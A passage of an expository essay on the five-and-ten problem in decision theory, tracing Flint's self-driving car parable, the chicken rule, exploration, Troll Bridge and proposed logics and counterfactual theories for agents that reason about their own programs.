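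Demski and Garrabrant had replied to this kind of proposal two years before Flint made it. They say correct counterfactuals are easy to write down from outside because whoever describes the problem has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". Trying different actions in the hole is then simple, but making the hole was the harder part. An agent inside the world has no such description to start from, so it has to find out for itself which parts of the world depend on its choice.

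A change to the story shows when this matters. Suppose a thousand cars with the same program set out for the same destination at the same time. FAST is now a narrow road that would get a single car there at 1pm, but if all thousand take it, nobody arrives before 3pm. SLOW is a wide highway that gets everyone there at 2pm. While the road is still empty, a car that compares the routes directly, holding the other cars' choices fixed, predicts 1pm for FAST. The other cars predict the same, so they all take FAST and arrive at 3pm. P was an absurd forecast in Flint's story, but it is correct here.

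A designer who knew about the other cars could set all thousand choices together. This is the outside view again, with a thousand choices left open instead of one. Proof search appealed to Slepnev and MIRI because it might find the connections between such choices without a designer to point them out. The five-and-ten problem shows that the simplest version of proof search can't be trusted even with one car and two empty roads.

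Flint is right that the engineers made a bad choice and that the passenger needs a better car, not a better theory of counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant probably wouldn't disagree, given their disclaimer about future machines. But Flint's remedy doesn't answer their question, because it assumes a designer who already knows where the agent ends and the world begins. That assumption is safe for a route planner but much less safe for a system that has to deal with copies or predictions of itself.

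Flint ends the parable by suggesting a deeper cause, which is that the trouble might have to do with how the car used the agent model. This is his name for dividing the world into an agent with a fixed decision procedure and an environment, linked by observations and actions. He had already criticized the model in April 2021. *Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021) lists twelve mistakes that it encourages, most of them due to the assumption that the decision procedure never changes. For example, a machine that looks for fixed values behind human behavior will misread children, whose values change as they grow up. Another mistake is putting ourselves "into the shoes" of a machine. Flint's example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a subject wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely each result of the toss is. The answer is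 hard to settle from the subject's point of view, but Flint argues that from the outside it is easy to pick a design that serves whatever objective one has.

The car's derivation only partly supports this suspicion. An agent that kept strictly to the agent model would treat its own action as a free input, as Alexei does with his controller, and would compare the two roads correctly. The car goes wrong because it also uses its route-choosing program to derive facts about what it will do. Flint came closer to this explanation in the discussion under the parable, where he said that the problem is "about how those self-models are used". The fixed procedure does matter, since the car can predict its reaction to a proof of P only because its program has a set rule for proofs. But letting the car revise its rules wouldn't obviously help, because the car could also reason about the program that does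 the revising.

*Embedded Agency* inspired Flint's April post, but he and MIRI's researchers reach different conclusions. They wanted to extend the theory of agents to agents inside the world, while he would look for "a post-agent model" that doesn't divide agent from world. He doesn't say in either post what that model would be. It would still need to account for the road the car doesn't take, because any machine that chooses between two roads has to compare both but drives on only one.

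## Can the car be repaired without taking away its self-knowledge?

Adding one rule makes Flint's car take the right road and lets it keep its map and the text of its own program. Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in 2011, and Slepnev (2011) published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, with a proof that it works. It is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

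### The chicken rule

In the car's procedure, the rule comes just before the main search:

> For each route, look for a proof that the car will not take it. If there is one, take that route at once.

A car whose proof system is sound never has to act on this rule, even though the rule looks like mere contrariness. The rule works by making certain proofs impossible, including P.

1. From the map, the car's system proves "if FAST is taken, I arrive at 1pm".
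2. Suppose it also proves P. Then it proves "if FAST is taken, I arrive at 3pm".
3. The car can't arrive at both times, so the system proves that the car does not take FAST.
4. The chicken rule turns up that proof, and the car takes FAST.
5. The system has now proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. So it has no proof of P.

Löb's theorem still holds, but the car can no longer prove the theorem's premise, □P → P, because a proof of P wouldn't make the car take SLOW.

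The same argument rules out every sentence that gives a wrong time for either road. Only the correct sentence of the nine is left, so shuffling them no longer affects the result.

All this assumes that the search finds every proof that exists. Slepnev gave his agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. A car that searches only for proofs up to a certain length would need a slightly higher limit for the chicken rule than for the main search, because step 3 adds a few lines to any proof of P.

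The car loses the ability to prove which route it will take. In Slepnev's words, determinism stays "just out of the formal system's reach". An outsider who assumes that the car's system is sound can work out that it takes FAST, but the car can't, because it can't prove that its own system is sound.

A less contrary car could perhaps be designed like the agent that Benson-Tilsen studied. It would test arrival times for each road in a fixed order, keep the first one it can prove for each, and compare the two times.

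For each route, such a car can keep only the true travel time or the first one it tries. If it could prove a false travel time for a route, it could also prove that it won't take that route. It could then prove any travel time for that route, including the first one it tries.

If the car tries 3pm first for FAST and 2pm first for SLOW, a proof that it won't take FAST would make it keep those times and therefore take SLOW. By Löb's theorem, that proof exists, so the passenger is late again. If the car instead tries 1pm first for both routes, a proof that it won't take FAST would make it keep 1pm for FAST. Since no time is better than 1pm, the proof can't stop the car from taking FAST, and the car takes that route.

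Benson-Tilsen's theorem generalizes this. An agent of this kind is guaranteed to choose the best action, whatever the actions' actual outcomes, only if it tries the best possible outcome first for every action. Other orders can succeed by luck. He regards trying the best outcome first as another form of the chicken rule, because the agent then gives the highest rating to any action it has ruled out.

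He doesn't much like the result, because an agent that follows the chicken rule seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". He doesn't know whether such an agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitely small value. He calls his theorem "some small evidence" that crippled self-knowledge may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

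### Uncertainty and random exploration

Real machines are never quite certain what they will do, because even a program that knows its own code perfectly may not know the state of the hardware it runs on. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't remove the problem, although people often suggest that it does.

One problem is that an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still be misled by the spurious proof within that 95%. The car would then put 95% weight on FAST being an hour slower than SLOW, and it would choose FAST only if the remaining 5% favored FAST by more than nineteen hours.

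Uncertainty lets the car forecast what would happen on a road it never takes, but the forecast can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do other harmful things as well, so the agent expects going right to end badly. This is a fair prediction about damaged agents, but it isn't evidence about the road on the right. Demski and Garrabrant write that if this prediction is the agent's only reason for going left, "you've gone wrong".

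The car could instead gather evidence by occasionally driving down FAST. Under epsilon-exploration, an agent takes each action with some small probability, however it currently rates that action. After enough trips, a car that explores and learns from the results would find out that FAST gets it there at 1pm. The car must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploring days as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is close to the chicken rule.

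For one car on empty roads, this repair works, though it is wasteful. It goes wrong when others respond to what the agent *usually* does. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A theft that happens only as a rare random experiment may go unpredicted or unpunished, so the experiment makes stealing look profitable, even though an applicant with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. The thousand identical cars from the previous section would have the same problem. If one car explored FAST while the others stayed on the highway, it would arrive at 1pm, but if they all learned from its trip and took FAST, they would all arrive at 3pm.

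Exploration can also be dangerous. Demski has pointed out that an agent forced to try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a more surprising weakness, which Sam Eisenstat found. Abram Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge* (2019) with a story about an agent that wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth +10, and wading across is worth 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and that outcome is worth −10. In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in the agent's own logic, Peano arithmetic, so the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

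The agent tries to prove what payoff each action gives, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. This design avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument is valid in the agent's logic.

1. Suppose □B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its program, it crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays +10, or at least 0.
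4. Together with B, that gives two different payoffs for crossing, so arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. Arithmetic also proves that the agent does cross, since anyone can check the search that led it to. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 establish B, so □B → B.
8. By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic proves B.

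The agent wades. Yet Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge would have held.

Like P in Flint's story, B is true because the agent doesn't take the action. But the proof of B never includes the step "the agent does not cross", so the chicken rule isn't triggered. Flint's car would have the same problem if the bridge were on FAST and an explosion delayed the car until 3pm. Even with the chicken rule, the car could then prove P and would go back to taking SLOW.

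Demski objects that the logical agent is *certain* the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't blame the agent for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

The same problem arises for an agent that weighs probabilities. Demski's version gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It takes any action that has probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. Suppose B has a proof and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of anything that has a proof, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. Only the zero-probability rule could have made it cross, so the troll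 blows up the bridge. This again shows that □B → B, so B is again provable.

The argument holds however small the harm from an explosion and however unlikely the agent first thought an explosion was. Even if an explosion lowered utility by only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse a chance at +10. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, also stresses that the agent refuses whatever its prior beliefs, using a version where a safe crossing is worth +1.

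Some readers thought the agent was right. One explained that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. It would be foolish for the player to reject the move on the grounds that only bad players endanger their queen and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. Under questioning, he conceded that a player may reason this way with independent grounds for thinking it a bad player's move. He said the mistake is to call a move dumb only because one would play badly after it, while expecting to play badly only because the move is dumb. He was less sure that the logical agent makes this mistake than that the probabilistic one does. That seems right, since the probabilistic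 agent could have crossed as a calculated risk and had no separate reason to think crossing was dumb.

Experience doesn't protect the agent either. Demski considers an agent that explores at random and uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The troll now also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an experiment. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 on each ordinary crossing, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. Demski omits the proof of this result, which he says is a little more complicated than the others.

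He calls the outcome a "catch-22". Agents need the chicken rule, or something like it, to block spurious proofs, but the rule also allows the proof of B. Dropping it would allow the spurious proofs again, and he considers those much more common. One could also decide that Troll Bridge is too hard and accept that agents will fail at it.

The choice is easy for a route planner, since no real road blows up because of the driver's reasons for taking it. Demski himself says such trolls aren't high on his list of concerns. But MIRI was looking for a general account of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and Troll Bridge counts against the chicken rule as such an account.

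### Changing the logic

Since both bad proofs rely on Löb's theorem, one could try to reason in a logic where the theorem fails. Ahrenbach constructs two such logics for knowledge and belief in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024). He gives up condition 3 from the proof of the theorem, □A → □□A, which for belief means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. His agents have consistent beliefs and true knowledge, but they don't always know what they know.

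This wouldn't help the car. Its □ stands for provability, and all three conditions hold for provability in any system with enough arithmetic. A designer can choose different axioms for belief, but the car could still find the proof of P. Ahrenbach offers his logics for agents resembling humans and contrasts them with Critch's programs, which act on proofs. He also leaves open whether his agents would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot's cooperation with its copy in that game depends on Löb's theorem.

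In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Weaver keeps ordinary provability and adds a weaker notion, assertibility, for which a system can affirm its own soundness. If a sentence would justify an action, so would the claim that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible. The proposal is meant for agents that can't trust their own reasoning. It adds grounds for acting and removes none, so a car built on it could still act on P.

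### Changing the counterfactual

In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat traces the problem to the agent reasoning backwards, from "the agent takes this action" to "its proof search must have succeeded". The search causes the action, so someone considering the action's effects shouldn't revise their view of the search. Statisticians who work with causal diagrams avoid this mistake by cutting the links between an event and its causes before asking about its effects. Eisenstat writes that logic has no good equivalent yet. Soares and Fallenstein had tried both diagrams and proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

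The conjecture in Eisenstat's title was that short proofs show the real consequences of an action. In his counterexample, an action yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The proof that the action yields 0 is short, while any proof that it yields 10 is too long for the agent to find. The counterexample is a problem for *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), a LessWrong post that also relies on proof length. Its method guarantees that any proof of "the agent does not take action A" is longer than the proof of what A leads to. That would stop the car from reaching P by first proving that it won't take FAST. But Eisenstat's short proof, like the proof of B, doesn't use such a statement as a step.

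In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski answers by distinguishing two kinds of expectation. A conditional expectation is what the agent expects after adding "I cross" to what it knows. A counterfactual expectation is what it expects crossing to bring about. Demski argues that the two should agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose, but that the agent shouldn't compute the second from the first. Then, even supposing that B has a proof, the agent could still expect +10 from the bridge and cross for a good reason. The troll would leave the bridge alone, and the argument for □B → B would fail.

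This would help the car because it would hold a forecast of 1pm for FAST that a proof of P couldn't overturn. It is harder to explain where such forecasts come from and what keeps them accurate. If the rules are too permissive, experience may never correct a bad forecast. Demski describes an agent in a small Newcomb's problem that takes only the large box, finds $10, and concludes that it would have had $11 by taking both. It never sees what taking both pays, so it can apparently hold this belief forever. Stricter rules might force the two expectations to agree and make the proof of B possible again. Demski thought in 2021 that his approach had a high chance of basically solving the problem, but he also wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out".

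Nobody has since produced a solution that the field accepts. LessWrong's reference entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, still presents the puzzle as the question of how to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of learning agents that are part of the world they predict. The theory allows agents' choices to depend on one another, and two players can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it judges the agents' behavior by a method for evaluating counterfactuals that everyone agreed on beforehand, and the paper acknowledges that any such method "requires making assumptions". MIRI wanted to know which assumptions are correct and how an agent could discover them.

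A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* helps explain why proposals keep appearing without settling the matter. The commenter blames the five-and-ten problem on confusing the two kinds of "if", and doesn't think it is particularly hard to invent a formal system that avoids the problem. It is much harder to find one that also recognizes copies of the agent and solves the Troll Bridge problem.

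Agents that do no logical reasoning about themselves avoid the Löbian failure. Demski's example is a typical reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. A troll that punishes exploration can keep such a learner off the bridge, but only if the learner starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing. If it starts with a high estimate, it crosses and receives its +10 reward. A car that learned its routes this way would not need proofs about its own program, or the self-knowledge that its engineers gave it. Demski doubts that the question disappears for very capable learners, since he expects them to reason logically internally, even if this isn't visible in the learning algorithm. He finds it plausible that training would remove any reasoning that fails at the bridge without revealing what the correct reasoning is.
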